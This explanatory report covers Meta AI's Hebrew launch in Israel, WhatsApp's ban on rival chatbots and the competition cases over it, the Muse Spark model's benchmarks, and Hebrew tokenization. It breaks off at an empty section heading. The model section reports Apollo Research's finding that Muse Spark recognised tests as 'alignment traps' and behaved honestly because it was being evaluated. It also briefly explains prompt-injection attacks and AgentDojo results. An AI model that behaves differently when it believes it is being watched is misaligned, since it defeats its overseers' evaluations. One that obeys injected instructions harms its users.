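# Meta AI's launch in Israel in summer 2026 and its early problems

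## What Meta AI is and how long Israel waited for it

Meta, the American company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched its AI assistant, Meta AI, in Israel and in Hebrew on 30 June 2026. People often date the launch to July, probably because Israeli media kept reporting it as new for weeks. On 18 July the Israeli business daily Globes published *העוזר האישי של מטא מגיע לישראל, אבל לא הכול חלק* ("Meta's personal assistant arrives in Israel, but not everything is smooth"), a hands-on test by one journalist, Nevo Trabelsi (2026), with no statistical sample.

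Two reports from 30 June confirm the June launch date. Trabelsi reported the launch in Globes at 09:57, in *מטא משיקה את עוזר ה-AI האישי בישראל ובעברית. מה זה אומר?* (2026) ("Meta launches its personal AI assistant in Israel and in Hebrew. What does that mean?"). Raphael Kahan (2026) wrote on the news site Ynet, in *בוואטסאפ ובמשקפיים* ("On WhatsApp and in the glasses"), that Meta had launched the assistant "today". The July dates come from later coverage. On 4 July, Channel 13 television posted a segment from its morning show, *מה עומד מאחורי הפיצ'ר החדש בוואטסאפ?* (2026) ("What is behind the new feature in WhatsApp?"), with a summary saying that Meta "is launching" the tool. Trabelsi's headline two weeks later still described the assistant as arriving. Everything-PR's *meta ai lands in israel in hebrew inside whatsapp*, published on a public relations site, gives the date as "early July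 2026" but credits Kahan, whose Hebrew article is from 30 June.

### From a question to an answer

An AI assistant is a program that people address in ordinary language, and that writes back, makes pictures or does small jobs for them. The user types into a chat window, and a language model produces the reply. The model is a program that engineers have trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write and answer questions. Meta has changed the model behind Meta AI several times while keeping the product name. The assistant used Llama 3 in April 2024, Llama 3.2 by early 2025, and Muse Spark, announced in April 2026, by the time of the Israeli launch. Israelis who first opened Meta AI that summer therefore got a very different program from the one Americans had tried in 2023.

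Muse Spark is multimodal, meaning it can take in more than one kind of input, such as text and images. Kahan gives the example of a photograph of the contents of a fridge. Somebody in Haifa might send such a photograph to Meta AI in WhatsApp and ask in Hebrew what they can cook from it that night.

The phone sends the picture and the question to Meta's computers, which do nearly all the processing. Software there splits the question into tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) and replaces each with numbers, because the model can only work with numbers. Multimodal models typically divide a picture into small patches and turn each patch into numbers of the same kind. The model can then use the eggs in the photograph and the word "eggs" in the same calculation.

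According to its help page, Meta supplements what the user types with their location, to make responses more relevant, and their age, gender and interests, to personalise them. Two people who make the same request could in principle get different answers.

Then the model computes how probable each possible token is as the next piece of the answer. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text so far and runs the calculation again, repeating this hundreds of times for a full recipe. If the picture shows eggs, tomatoes and a pepper, "shakshuka" becomes a likely continuation. Muse Spark is also a reasoning model, so it produces intermediate steps before it replies, such as a list of the ingredients and of dishes that one missing item rules out. If the AI cannot answer a question, Meta may also pass the message and general information, such as the user's region, to selected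 partner companies to get a better result.

No step in that loop checks the fridge's contents again, so if the model has mistaken hummus for yoghurt, the recipe will read just as fluently.

To address the assistant in a group chat, a member types "@Meta AI" followed by the request, and the answer appears in the chat for everyone. When Meta promoted this feature in the Arab world, it used the example of a group of friends asking where to fly for the summer.

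### The rollout, from one country to most of Europe

Meta first presented the assistant on 27 September 2023, at its annual Connect conference. Snap had already released a chatbot in February of that year, and Google had begun public tests of Bard in March, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts new AI assistant and chatbots* (2023). In *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023), Meta described Meta AI as a beta, an unfinished version open to the public, for WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. It was available only in the United States.

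It stayed there for more than half a year. In April 2024, Meta's *Meet Your New Assistant* (2024) announced the first expansion, in English, to thirteen more countries. English is an official or de facto official language in all thirteen, which include Canada, Singapore, Malawi and Zimbabwe.

By 23 July 2024, Meta AI was available in 22 countries, according to Meta (2024), which also announced seven new language options. Most of the new countries were in Latin America. A 2024 item on Meta AI in the daily Israel Hayom drew on Latin American newspapers, so it is not evidence of an earlier Israeli launch. The countries Meta named in April and July, plus the United States, come to 21, so one more must have joined in between. It was probably India, since Hindi was among the new languages. It is very unlikely to have been Israel, because Trabelsi and Walla's *גם בעברית* (2026) ("In Hebrew too")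 both describe the June 2026 launch as the first there.

Israel's absence became more conspicuous in October 2024, when Meta published a plan to launch the assistant in 21 more places, six that day and fifteen "coming soon". Meta said this would be the assistant's first expansion into the Middle East. The list included Israel's neighbors Egypt and Jordan, and countries as hard to serve as Libya and Yemen, but not Israel. TechRadar's *Meta AI can imagine anything… except operating in the EU* took its title from the European Union's absence from the same list.

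Meta began the Middle Eastern part of the plan on 2 February 2025, launching the assistant in Arabic. Arab News' *Meta AI launches in Middle East, extends support for Arabic language* (2025) described the rollout as gradual. Meta named ten countries: Algeria, Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Libya, Morocco, Saudi Arabia, Tunisia, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen. Sudan had been on the October list but was not on this one, which may be why Meta now counted 42 countries instead of the 43 it had projected. Meta again left out Israel, although an Arabic version now existed and about a fifth of Israeli citizens are Arabs. Meta said nearly 700 million people worldwide used the assistant each month, up from almost 500 million in October.

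Meta AI came to Europe next, in March 2025. According to MacRumors' *Meta Rolls Out AI Assistant Across Europe*, Meta had paused its plans there over regulatory concerns, and it then released a reduced, text-only version in six languages for 41 European countries and 21 overseas territories. The company said it wanted the European version to match the American one over time.

These are the main steps, with the Israeli launch for comparison:

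| Date | Where Meta AI opened | Languages | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2023 | United States | English | Axios, Meta |
| April 2024 | Australia, Canada, Ghana, Jamaica, Malawi, New Zealand, Nigeria, Pakistan, Singapore, South Africa, Uganda, Zambia, Zimbabwe | English | Meta |
| 23 July 2024 | Argentina, Cameroon, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico, Peru | French, German, Hindi (in two scripts), Italian, Portuguese and Spanish added | Meta |
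| 9 October 2024 | Bolivia, Brazil, Guatemala, Paraguay, Philippines, United Kingdom | Tagalog added | Meta |
| 2 February 2025 | Ten countries of the Middle East and North Africa | Arabic added | Arab News, Meta |
| March 2025 | 41 European countries, 21 overseas territories | Six languages | MacRumors |
| 30 June 2026 | Israel | Hebrew added | Kahan |

Israel thus waited 33 months from the American debut, and nearly 17 from the day its neighbours got the assistant in Arabic.

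### What Israelis could use in the meantime

Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which have Meta AI built in, went on sale in Israel well before Israelis could use Meta AI. They look like ordinary sunglasses and contain a camera, microphones and small speakers. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta and Ray-Ban’s AI glasses arrive in Israel*, an undated article probably from around June 2025, announced that the Dynamica chain was selling three models at NIS 1,499. It praised the glasses for recognising objects, translating in real time and answering spoken questions, but did not distinguish what they could do in general from what they could do in Israel.

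In Ynetnews' undated *The future is already on my face*, the columnist Hillel Fuld reported on several months of daily use of Meta's glasses and wrote that most of the AI features "aren't available in Israel yet". The camera and music worked, and the glasses read incoming messages aloud and let Fuld send replies. Fuld did not name the few AI features that worked, so there is no reliable list of them, and this is one enthusiast's account. It is consistent with Meta's explanation that, where the AI features had not yet opened, owners would use the Meta AI app only to set up and manage the glasses. An Israeli owner could therefore have the Meta AI app on their phone without access to the assistant in it.

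It is unclear how much the June 2026 launch changed for these owners. Kahan mentioned the glasses in the launch-day headline and called the assistant fairly useful for people who own them. But that same month Meta announced the Muse Spark version for Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses only in the United States and Canada, and in September 2026 Israel was still not on Meta's list of *AI glasses supported countries*.

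The status of the Dynamica sale is also unclear. The Jerusalem Post had written that Israelis could now "officially" buy the glasses, but in October 2026 NEWSru.co.il's *В Израиле началась официальная продажа "умных" очков Meta* (2026), in Russian, reported that official sales were only just beginning. Walla's *לצלם בלי להוציא את הטלפון* (2026) ("Taking pictures without taking out the phone") described an official import by the optical chain Erroca. Perhaps Dynamica had sold the glasses without the backing of Meta or its manufacturing partner, EssilorLuxottica, but no source confirms or rules this out. Even in October, NEWSru.co.il cautioned that live translation and spoken answers depended on country and language.

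Meta also left Israel out when it released AI features in WhatsApp. One was Writing Help, which takes a user's draft and, when the user taps a pencil icon, offers rewrites in a chosen style, such as professional or humorous. The recipient cannot tell that the tool was used. Writing Help runs on Private Processing, which users must first turn on and which Meta says prevents even the company from reading the text. According to Ynetnews' *WhatsApp launches AI-powered writing assistant*, Meta released the tool in English in the United States and some other countries and planned more languages for later that year, but had no date for Hebrew support or a launch in Israel.

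Israeli startups could build products on Llama, the family of models then behind Meta AI, while their founders could not open the assistant in WhatsApp. Meta gave the models away and ran an accelerator, a support programme for young companies, for AI startups in Israel. In Ynetnews' *Meta launches AI accelerator program in Israel for promising startups*, a Meta representative recommended the newly released Llama 3.3 to developers.

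### No stated reason for the delay

Meta does not appear to have explained why Israel waited so long. In its help centre, Meta says only that the Meta AI app and website "are not yet available everywhere", and it gives no reasons for any country.

The launch coverage does not show that regulation delayed Meta AI in Israel, though readers might come away with that impression. Kahan wrote that strict privacy rules had sometimes delayed similar launches in the United States and Europe. The Yeshiva World's *META AI ARRIVES IN ISRAEL* mentioned delays in "some countries" over data privacy. Neither connected those delays to Israel.

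The lack of a Hebrew version looks like a better guess. Meta's early expansions did follow the languages it had ready, and Israel opened on the day Hebrew did. But the European launch suggests that language doesn't fully explain the delay. Meta opened in 41 European countries with only six languages, so it was evidently willing to launch where many people would have to use the assistant in a foreign language. It could have offered Israelis English or Arabic on the same terms in 2025, and only Meta knows why it did not.

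Trabelsi noted in July 2026 that Israeli consumers had already grown used to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini by the time Meta AI arrived.

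## WhatsApp's rule against rival chatbots

In the summer of 2026, Israelis could use ChatGPT or Gemini in a browser or an app, but not inside WhatsApp. Meta had barred other companies' general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp in January, and it let them back only in countries where the law required it to.

Outside companies reach WhatsApp users through the WhatsApp Business API. A company registers a phone number, and WhatsApp forwards messages sent to that number to the company's server. Software there writes a reply, which WhatsApp delivers as an ordinary chat message. An airline can use the API to answer questions about baggage. An AI company can connect a language model to it, so that users have a general assistant among their contacts without installing anything. Meta AI is part of WhatsApp itself, so rules for the API do not limit it.

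OpenAI brought ChatGPT to WhatsApp in December 2024, and the AI search company Perplexity followed in April 2025, according to TechBriefly's *Meta bans general chatbots from WhatsApp Business API* (2025). Both had popular apps and websites of their own, but smaller companies relied much more on WhatsApp. Luzia and Zapia, two chatbot makers with many users in Latin America, told CADE (2026), Brazil's competition authority, that WhatsApp had become the main way Brazilians reached their services.

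### The terms of October 2025

Meta introduced the ban on 15 October 2025, in new terms for WhatsApp's business interface. The text, which 9to5Mac published, bars "AI Providers" from the interface when AI is "the primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality". A restaurant may therefore use a language model to take bookings, but OpenAI may not offer the same model as an assistant. Meta decides "in its sole discretion" what counts as primary, so a travel agency whose booking bot also answers general questions about history or medicine would have to guess whether the ban applied to it.

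The ban applied to new providers immediately and to existing ones from 15 January 2026, according to the law firm TLT's *AI chatbots and competition law*. OpenAI confirmed that its WhatsApp contact would stop working after that date. Teresa Ribera, the European Commission's competition chief, later listed ChatGPT, Perplexity, Luzia and Poke as assistants that people could use in WhatsApp until January, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored* (2026).

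Meta argued in its defence that chatbots strained systems designed for other traffic, and that it had built the interface for businesses talking to their customers. It also argued that losing WhatsApp would not keep AI companies out of the market, because they had many other ways to reach people, such as apps, websites and search engines.

### Italy and the European Union

The Italian case began before the ban. Meta added its assistant to WhatsApp in Italy in March 2025, and in July the Italian competition authority, AGCM, opened an investigation into whether Meta was "imposing" it on users, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority launches investigation into Meta*. In November AGCM expanded the case to cover the new terms.

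Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a company to abuse a dominant market position, though dominance itself is legal. Because proving abuse can take years, an authority can order interim measures to preserve the existing situation while it investigates. It has to show that there appears to be an abuse and that waiting could cause serious and irreparable harm, which requires much less proof than a final ruling.

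AGCM found on 24 December 2025 that Meta's terms met both conditions. According to AGCM's *A576* (2025), the terms could harm consumers by limiting market access and technical development in chatbots, and AGCM ordered Meta to suspend them immediately. A Meta spokesperson called the decision "fundamentally flawed" in Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). Meta nevertheless let the chatbots continue in Italy but blocked them elsewhere. AGCM planned to finish the full investigation by 31 December 2026, according to PPC Land's *Italy opens antitrust probe into Meta over WhatsApp AI chatbot exclusion*.

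The European Commission opened its own case on 4 December 2025, at first covering every EU country except Italy, and sent Meta formal objections in February 2026. On 4 March, Meta responded by readmitting rival assistants for a fee. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about strain, since a paid message loads the system as much as a free one, though a fee could discourage traffic or pay for more capacity. The Commission sent further objections on 15 April, concluding that the fee in practice amounted to a ban, and added Italy to its case. A hearing followed on 5 May (PPC Land, *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*, 2026).

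On 9 June 2026, three weeks before the Israeli launch, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival chatbots' free access to WhatsApp within five working days. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) reports the Commission's finding that WhatsApp had, at first sight, dominated consumer messaging in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) since at least January 2023. The Commission treated the ban as a refusal of access to infrastructure that Meta had developed for other companies and previously opened to them. It also stressed timing, because the market for assistants was young and small companies could still challenge large ones.

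Meta must keep access free until the Commission reaches a final decision, which has no legal deadline. Disobeying could cost Meta up to 10% of a year's turnover. The Commission has used this power only once before under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom. Meta said it would appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Ordered by EU to Halt WhatsApp Curbs on AI Rivals* (2026), but in mid-October it still listed access across the area as free.

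### Brazil and Türkiye

In Brazil, Luzia and Zapia complained in November 2025, and CADE's investigators ordered Meta on 12 January 2026 to suspend the terms. The investigators saw strong signs that Meta was abusing a dominant position and an imminent risk of irreversible damage. Meta won a court suspension of the order within two weeks. It confirmed the suspension to the legal news service MLex, which reported it in *Meta wins ruling to lift CADE's block on WhatsApp's AI chatbot terms*.

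CADE's tribunal, its decision-making body, unanimously upheld the order on 4 March. Meta had argued that chatbots could overload WhatsApp and that their makers did not depend on it. According to CADE, the commissioners replied that excluding the chatbots altogether would be disproportionate, and that the order only kept things as they had been. A federal court later revoked the suspension Meta had won and found CADE's order proportionate, according to Araujo and Martins (2026), in *Boletim PFE/Cade*.

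Meta then began charging for access in Brazil too. From 11 March it charged $0.0625 for each message a chatbot sent, the same as for a marketing message, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction*. At that price, a person who gets ten replies a day would cost the chatbot's maker $18.75 over a 30-day month, on top of the cost of running the model, and few companies could afford that for a free assistant.

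Meta argued that CADE had forbidden it to exclude chatbots but not to charge them, and that the price was commercially reasonable. CADE's tribunal disagreed in April. The rapporteur, Carlos Jacques, linked the fee to "constructive refusal to deal", in which a company formally offers access but on terms so costly that rivals stay out. CADE announced that the tribunal had kept in place a fine of 250,000 reais a day until Meta complied in full.

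Even so, Meta's price list still showed a charge for Brazil in October. If the fine ran without a break from the April announcement, it would have reached about 44 million reais by then. It is unclear whether Meta has paid any of it. Even when an authority makes Meta admit rivals, they still have to decide whether returning is worthwhile. ChatGPT had not returned to WhatsApp in Brazil by August, when VC I.A.'s *Ainda é possível usar o ChatGPT no WhatsApp?* (2026) reported that the integration had ended because of the new terms.

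Türkiye's Competition Board acted next, deciding on 14 May 2026 to investigate both the ban and Meta AI's integration into WhatsApp under the Turkish law against abuse of dominance. It found serious signs of a violation and imposed an interim measure to prevent irreparable damage. The Turkish Competition Authority's *It was Decided to Initiate an Investigation and Impose an Interim Measure* (2026), published on 5 June, requires conditions that do not hinder rival assistants "de facto and economically". The Board evidently chose this wording because of what had happened with fees elsewhere. Meta opened WhatsApp to rivals in Türkiye on 15 October, free of charge.

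The competition commission of COMESA, a trade bloc in eastern and southern Africa, also received a complaint in January 2026. As of February, TLT knew of no decision by the commission and no announcement by the British authority on the terms.

### The rule in Israel

The ban applied in Israel when Meta AI launched there. *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) states Meta's general rule, which permits other companies' general-purpose assistants only where the law requires it. The page, which Meta updated on 15 October 2026, names 32 countries, and Israel is not among them. Meta applies the rule according to the dialling code of the user's number, so the ban covers people with Israeli numbers (+972).

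| Users' country | Rival general assistants | What Meta charges the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Allowed | Nothing since 13 May 2026; per message from 16 February until then |
| 29 other countries of the European Economic Area | Allowed | Nothing since 13 May 2026; per message from 11 March until then |
| Brazil | Allowed | Per message since 11 March 2026 |
| Türkiye | Allowed since 15 October 2026 | Nothing |
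| Israel and all other countries | Barred | Not applicable |

Meta AI was therefore the only general assistant that Meta's rules allowed inside WhatsApp in Israel on 30 June. Israeli banks and shops could still run their own service bots, and a small general assistant may have operated despite the rule.

The Israel Competition Authority appears to have taken no public step against the rule. Until it or an Israeli court acts, Meta has no obvious reason to treat Israel like Italy. An Israeli complainant could reuse the arguments from the foreign cases, since the terms are the same and nearly everyone in Israel uses WhatsApp. But wide use alone would not be enough, because the authorities abroad also had to find that WhatsApp was dominant in a defined market and that closing it to rival chatbots could do lasting harm.

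### How many Israelis use WhatsApp, ChatGPT and Gemini

The best recent figures come from a May 2026 survey by the Geocartography Research Institute for the Israel Internet Association, a non-profit. According to CTech's *ChatGPT reaches 88% usage in Israel, beating Instagram* (2026), 99% of the Israeli public used WhatsApp, more than any other service in the survey. ChatGPT reached 88%, ahead of Instagram at 82%, Gemini at 73% and Microsoft's Copilot at 28%.

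Gemini had grown fastest. In the association's 2025 survey, which The Jerusalem Post (2025) covered, 49% had used Gemini, 85% ChatGPT and 28% Copilot. A year later, Copilot's share was the same and ChatGPT's had risen, but daily use of ChatGPT had fallen from 46% to 35%. Some Israelis may have moved part of their daily questions to Gemini. ChatGPT also left WhatsApp in January, between the two surveys, but the figures cannot show whether either change contributed to the fall.

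These percentages probably make ChatGPT look more established than it is. In the second quarter of 2025, the research company GWI asked internet users aged 16 and over which services they had used in the past month, and 49% of those in Israel had used ChatGPT, according to PhilSTAR Life. That is far below 85%, which makes sense because the question was stricter. But it is barely above the 46% who supposedly used ChatGPT every day that year, and it would be odd if almost all monthly users were daily users. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of people or taken place at different times of year. It seems safe to conclude that most Israelis had tried ChatGPT before Meta AI arrived, but it is less clear how many relied on it.

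### Whether a place inside WhatsApp wins users

Meta AI's great advantage in Israel is that it appeared in an app almost everyone already had. This may matter more than the quality of its answers, because people rarely compare assistants carefully and many will use whatever is in front of them. Ribera made a similar argument when announcing the June order, calling WhatsApp "a key entry point to reach consumers in Europe". Meta, however, told the authorities that WhatsApp was not the main channel for chatbots. If Meta was right, Meta AI should not gain much from being in WhatsApp either.

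The United States, where Meta had offered Meta AI in its apps since 2023, provides a rough test of how much that placement helps the assistant. *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that in a February 2026 survey of US adults, 44% said they ever used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot and 14% Meta AI. After more than two years in some of the country's most popular apps, Meta AI had about a third as many users as ChatGPT, which people mostly had to seek out.

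France is a closer match for Israel because WhatsApp is so common there. In Arcep's *Baromètre du Numérique 2026* (2026), a survey from the French telecoms regulator, 87% of messaging app users used WhatsApp. Yet ChatGPT led among AI tools with 63%, followed by Gemini with 13%, and all others together had 24%. Since Gemini came second, Meta AI cannot have had more than 13%.

Building an assistant into a familiar product seems to help it reach older people. Pew found that 61% of Americans under 30 used ChatGPT and 14% used Meta AI, compared with 19% and 10% of those 65 and over. Meta AI's share varies much less with age than ChatGPT's, and Copilot, which Microsoft builds into Windows, shows a similar pattern. Such assistants may reach people who would never look for one. But if the Israel Internet Association's figures are right, 82% of Israelis aged 55 and over had used ChatGPT by May 2026,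 so Israel has fewer such people to win over.

None of this cleanly separates the effect of placement from that of model quality. Pew asked its questions about two months before Meta announced Muse Spark, so its results apply to an assistant with good placement and an older model. They are fairly strong evidence that placement alone does not beat ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence about what a better model could do with the same placement. The Israeli launch is one of the first tests of that.

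It also matters whether people keep using an assistant after trying it. Pew's "ever use" counts someone who tried it once the same as someone who uses it every day. Meta's figure of more than a billion monthly users worldwide has a similar weakness, since one question in a month could be enough to count. An assistant inside WhatsApp should do especially well on both measures because it takes so little effort to try. Even for ChatGPT, only about two in five Israeli users came back daily in 2026, if both Israeli figures use the whole public as their base.

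A better measure would be how many of the people who first used Meta AI in a given week were still using it a month or two later. Meta can calculate this for Israel but does not appear to have published it. The Israel Internet Association's 2026 survey cannot provide this figure, because Geocartography finished the survey before Meta AI opened in Hebrew.

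## The model behind the assistant and its Hebrew

Muse Spark, the model behind Meta AI at its Israeli launch, scored close to the best models of April 2026 on general tests, but nobody appears to have published a score for its Hebrew. The evidence about its Hebrew is indirect and comes from how well language models in general handle the language and how rival models score in it.

### What Meta announced in April 2026

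Meta announced Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, twelve weeks before the Israeli launch. It was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a research unit Meta had created the year before. The unit's head, Alexandr Wang, joined as chief AI officer when Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of his company, Scale AI. Meta needed a better model because Llama 4 had disappointed developers in April 2025. Jeremy Kahn wrote in Fortune (*Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, 2026) that Meta later admitted using unreleased, specialised versions of Llama 4 to boost its test results.

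Meta let anyone download Llama, but it does not offer Muse Spark for download. It has not disclosed the model's architecture, training data or number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model, a rough measure of its size), according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Meta called the model "small and fast by design" in a newsroom post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). A small model would suit a free assistant because it costs less to run, but outsiders cannot tell how small Muse Spark is without a parameter count.

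Meta's technical announcement, also titled *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), describes Muse Spark as a "natively multimodal reasoning model", meaning that Meta designed it for pictures as well as text from the start, instead of attaching an image reader to a finished text model. Muse Spark accepts text, images and speech, and replies in text. It can also use what it sees in its reasoning. In one of Meta's examples, the user supplies a picture of a coffee machine and grinder and asks for an interactive lesson in making a latte. The model has to find the components, work out the order of the steps and write a web page that highlights the right part at each step.

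Meta trained the model to reason through reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers and penalizing it for thinking too long. On some tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, then lengthened its reasoning again and improved further. Users can choose between an Instant and a Thinking mode. A third mode, Contemplating, runs several copies of the model in parallel and combines their work.

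Meta also estimated that its new training method could match Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with "over an order of magnitude less compute", meaning less than a tenth as much. It based the estimate on a series of small models trained with the new method, fitting a curve to show how performance rises with computation. The estimate covers the computing power needed for training, not for answering users, and rests on Meta's own measurements.

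Everything-PR attributed the Hebrew assistant to Llama and Israeli-made models. The launch reports name Muse Spark, and so do Meta's own documents.

### Muse Spark beside its rivals

Kahn noted that Meta's published results still needed independent confirmation. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had early access to the model and provided some confirmation. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model came fourth on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, with a score of 52. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 at its release.

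| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (overall) | 52 | 57 | 57 | 53 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 89.5% | 92.8% | 94.3% | 92.7% | Meta |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 39.9% | 41.6% | 44.7% | – | Artificial Analysis |
| MMMU-Pro (problems with images) | 80.5% | – | 82.4% | – | Artificial Analysis |
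| CharXiv Reasoning (charts) | 86.4% | 82.8% | 80.2% | – | Meta |
| HealthBench Hard (health questions) | 42.8% | 40.1% | – | – | Meta |
| Coding Index | 47 | 57 | 56 | – | Artificial Analysis |

Muse Spark was strongest in health and in reading images. Meta had worked with more than 1,000 physicians on its health training data, and according to Kahn the model comfortably beat Gemini and Claude on HealthBench Hard. It used 58 million output tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, compared with 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6.

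Meta admitted "performance gaps" in coding and in "long-horizon agentic systems", in which a model carries out many dependent steps on its own and an early mistake can spoil the rest. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* lists scores on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions: 15.8 for Muse Spark, 18.6 for GPT-5.4, 40.7 for Gemini and 52.0 for Claude. Meta suspected, however, that Gemini and Claude had sometimes recalled winning solutions. These gaps probably matter little to people who want a recipe or a polite message to a landlord.

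Apollo Research, which examines models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had observed. Muse Spark often labelled a scenario an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. This makes some of Meta's tests of the model's behaviour harder to interpret. Meta investigated and found signs that recognising tests affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities, and released the model anyway.

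Muse Spark powered the Meta AI app and website from the first day. Meta began bringing it to WhatsApp on 12 May, seven weeks before the assistant launched in Israel.

### Version 1.1

Meta released an update on 9 July, nine days after the Israeli launch. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) focuses on the areas that were weak in April and reports large gains in coding and in operating a computer. Meta had also trained the model to divide a project among several copies of itself. The context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, grew from 262,000 tokens to a million.

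Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gives the new version 51 on the Intelligence Index, up eight points in three months from the original model's 43. The original scored 52 in April, so that figure belongs to a different scale. Meta's coding score rose from 59 to 71. The leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had 60 overall. Weiss (2026) pointed out in Fortune's *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that Meta did not compare version 1.1 with the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models. Version 1.1 trailed them on at least one coding leaderboard.

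For ordinary users, the most useful change may be that version 1.1 invents fewer answers. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Of the questions a model does not answer correctly, the hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly instead of, for example, admitting that it does not know. That rate fell from 73% to 38% because the new version guessed much less often. Out of 100 questions, it got 41 right and about 22 wrong, compared with 45 right and about 40 wrong for the old version.

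Version 1.1 also resists prompt injection much better. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, hoping an assistant will obey them. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) reports that attacks on the AgentDojo test succeeded 11.9% of the time against the old version and 0.7% against the new one. In April, Meta had treated prompt injection mostly as a future problem because users could not yet connect outside tools to Meta AI, but by July it considered it a current one.

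It is unclear when Israelis got the update. Meta announced version 1.1 for the Thinking mode of the Meta AI app and website and did not mention WhatsApp, but its evaluation report calls version 1.1 the model "powering Meta AI", without listing exceptions. An Israeli who tried the assistant in mid-July, when Globes published its test, could have had either version. The announcement does not mention Hebrew, so there is no particular reason to expect the update improved the assistant's Hebrew.

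### ובבית: four English words in one

Hebrew causes problems as soon as software splits a sentence into tokens. Engineers usually build the program that does the splitting, called a tokenizer, by counting which neighbouring characters appear together most often in a large sample of text, merging the most common pair into one unit, and repeating the process until the vocabulary reaches a fixed size. If most of the sample is English, common English words become single units while Hebrew words stay in fragments.

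Hebrew also attaches short words to the word that follows. The five letters of ובבית mean "and in the house":

- ו is "and".
- ב is "in". The word "the" merges with it and survives only as a vowel, which writers normally leave out.
- בית is "house".

The same letters can therefore also mean "and in a house". A tokenizer based on Hebrew grammar would cut the word into ו, ב and בית. One based on letter counts might produce ובב and ית, which splits "house" after its first letter. The model can still learn what the combination means, but it benefits less from training sentences where בית appears alone.

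*SemiticGPT 3B*, which describes a small model for Hebrew, Arabic, Persian and English, reports that Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, used 0.569 tokens per byte of Hebrew and 0.264 per byte of English. A Hebrew letter normally takes two bytes and an English letter one, so ובבית has 10 bytes and its translation, "and in the house", has 16, including spaces. At those average rates, the Hebrew would take 5.7 tokens, more than one per letter, and the English 4.2. SemiticGPT's own tokenizer, designed with Hebrew in mind, would need about two tokens for the Hebrew.

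Since a model writes one token at a time, extra tokens make its answers slower and more expensive. They also fill the context window sooner. A Hebrew document of 2,000 letters would take nearly 2,300 tokens with Llama 2's tokenizer and 780 with SemiticGPT's. Newer models tend to have larger vocabularies and use fewer tokens for Hebrew than Llama 2, but Meta does not appear to have published a figure for Muse Spark.

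The way Hebrew forms words causes problems even for a tokenizer with plenty of Hebrew in its sample. Many Hebrew words consist of a root, usually three consonants, and a pattern that goes around and between them. The root ס-פ-ר appears in סיפור ("story"), מספר ("number") and סופר ("writer"). Ordinary tokenizers can only make units out of neighbouring characters, so they cannot pick out the root in סופר, where the letter ו separates its first two letters.

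Gazit, Shmidman and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Splintering Nonconcatenative Languages for Better Tokenization* (2025). Their program, Splinter, rearranges each word before tokenization so that its meaningful parts are next to each other. They tested it on Hebrew, Arabic and Malay vocabularies and on small Hebrew models. *FIDEL* (2026), a study of Ethiopic languages, agrees that ordinary tokenizers cannot recover interleaved word parts, but describes Hebrew as the easier case. Hebrew leaves most vowels unwritten, so the written word is already close to its root, whereas Ethiopic scripts combine each consonant and its vowel in a single character.

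### ספר: one spelling, three words

Leaving out the vowels makes some words ambiguous, though. ספר can be *sefer* ("book"), *sapar* ("barber") or *safar* ("he counted"). Vowel marks distinguish the three (סֵפֶר, סַפָּר, סָפַר), but Israelis rarely use the marks outside poetry, prayer books and texts for children and learners.

Better tokenization does not help here, because all three words produce the same tokens. The model has to infer the meaning from the rest of the sentence. In הספר ספר ספרים, "the barber counted books", the model first assigns the same numbers to ספר whatever it means, then adjusts them in each layer according to the words nearby. The second word stands between a noun with "the" and a plural noun, so it is probably a verb. Books cannot count, so the first word is probably "barber". A model that gets this wrong will write "the book counted books", or something plausible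 that the sentence does not mean.

People work out such words without noticing, and large models usually can too when there is enough context, but short WhatsApp messages often provide very little. An assistant that reads its answer aloud also has to choose the vowels, and can mispronounce a sentence that was correct on the screen.

Solving the problem by adding vowel marks to every text would make the texts longer. The word סֵפֶר takes ten bytes with the marks instead of six, and a model that has rarely seen them in training may handle the word worse with them than without.

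### Gender, mixed text and scarce data

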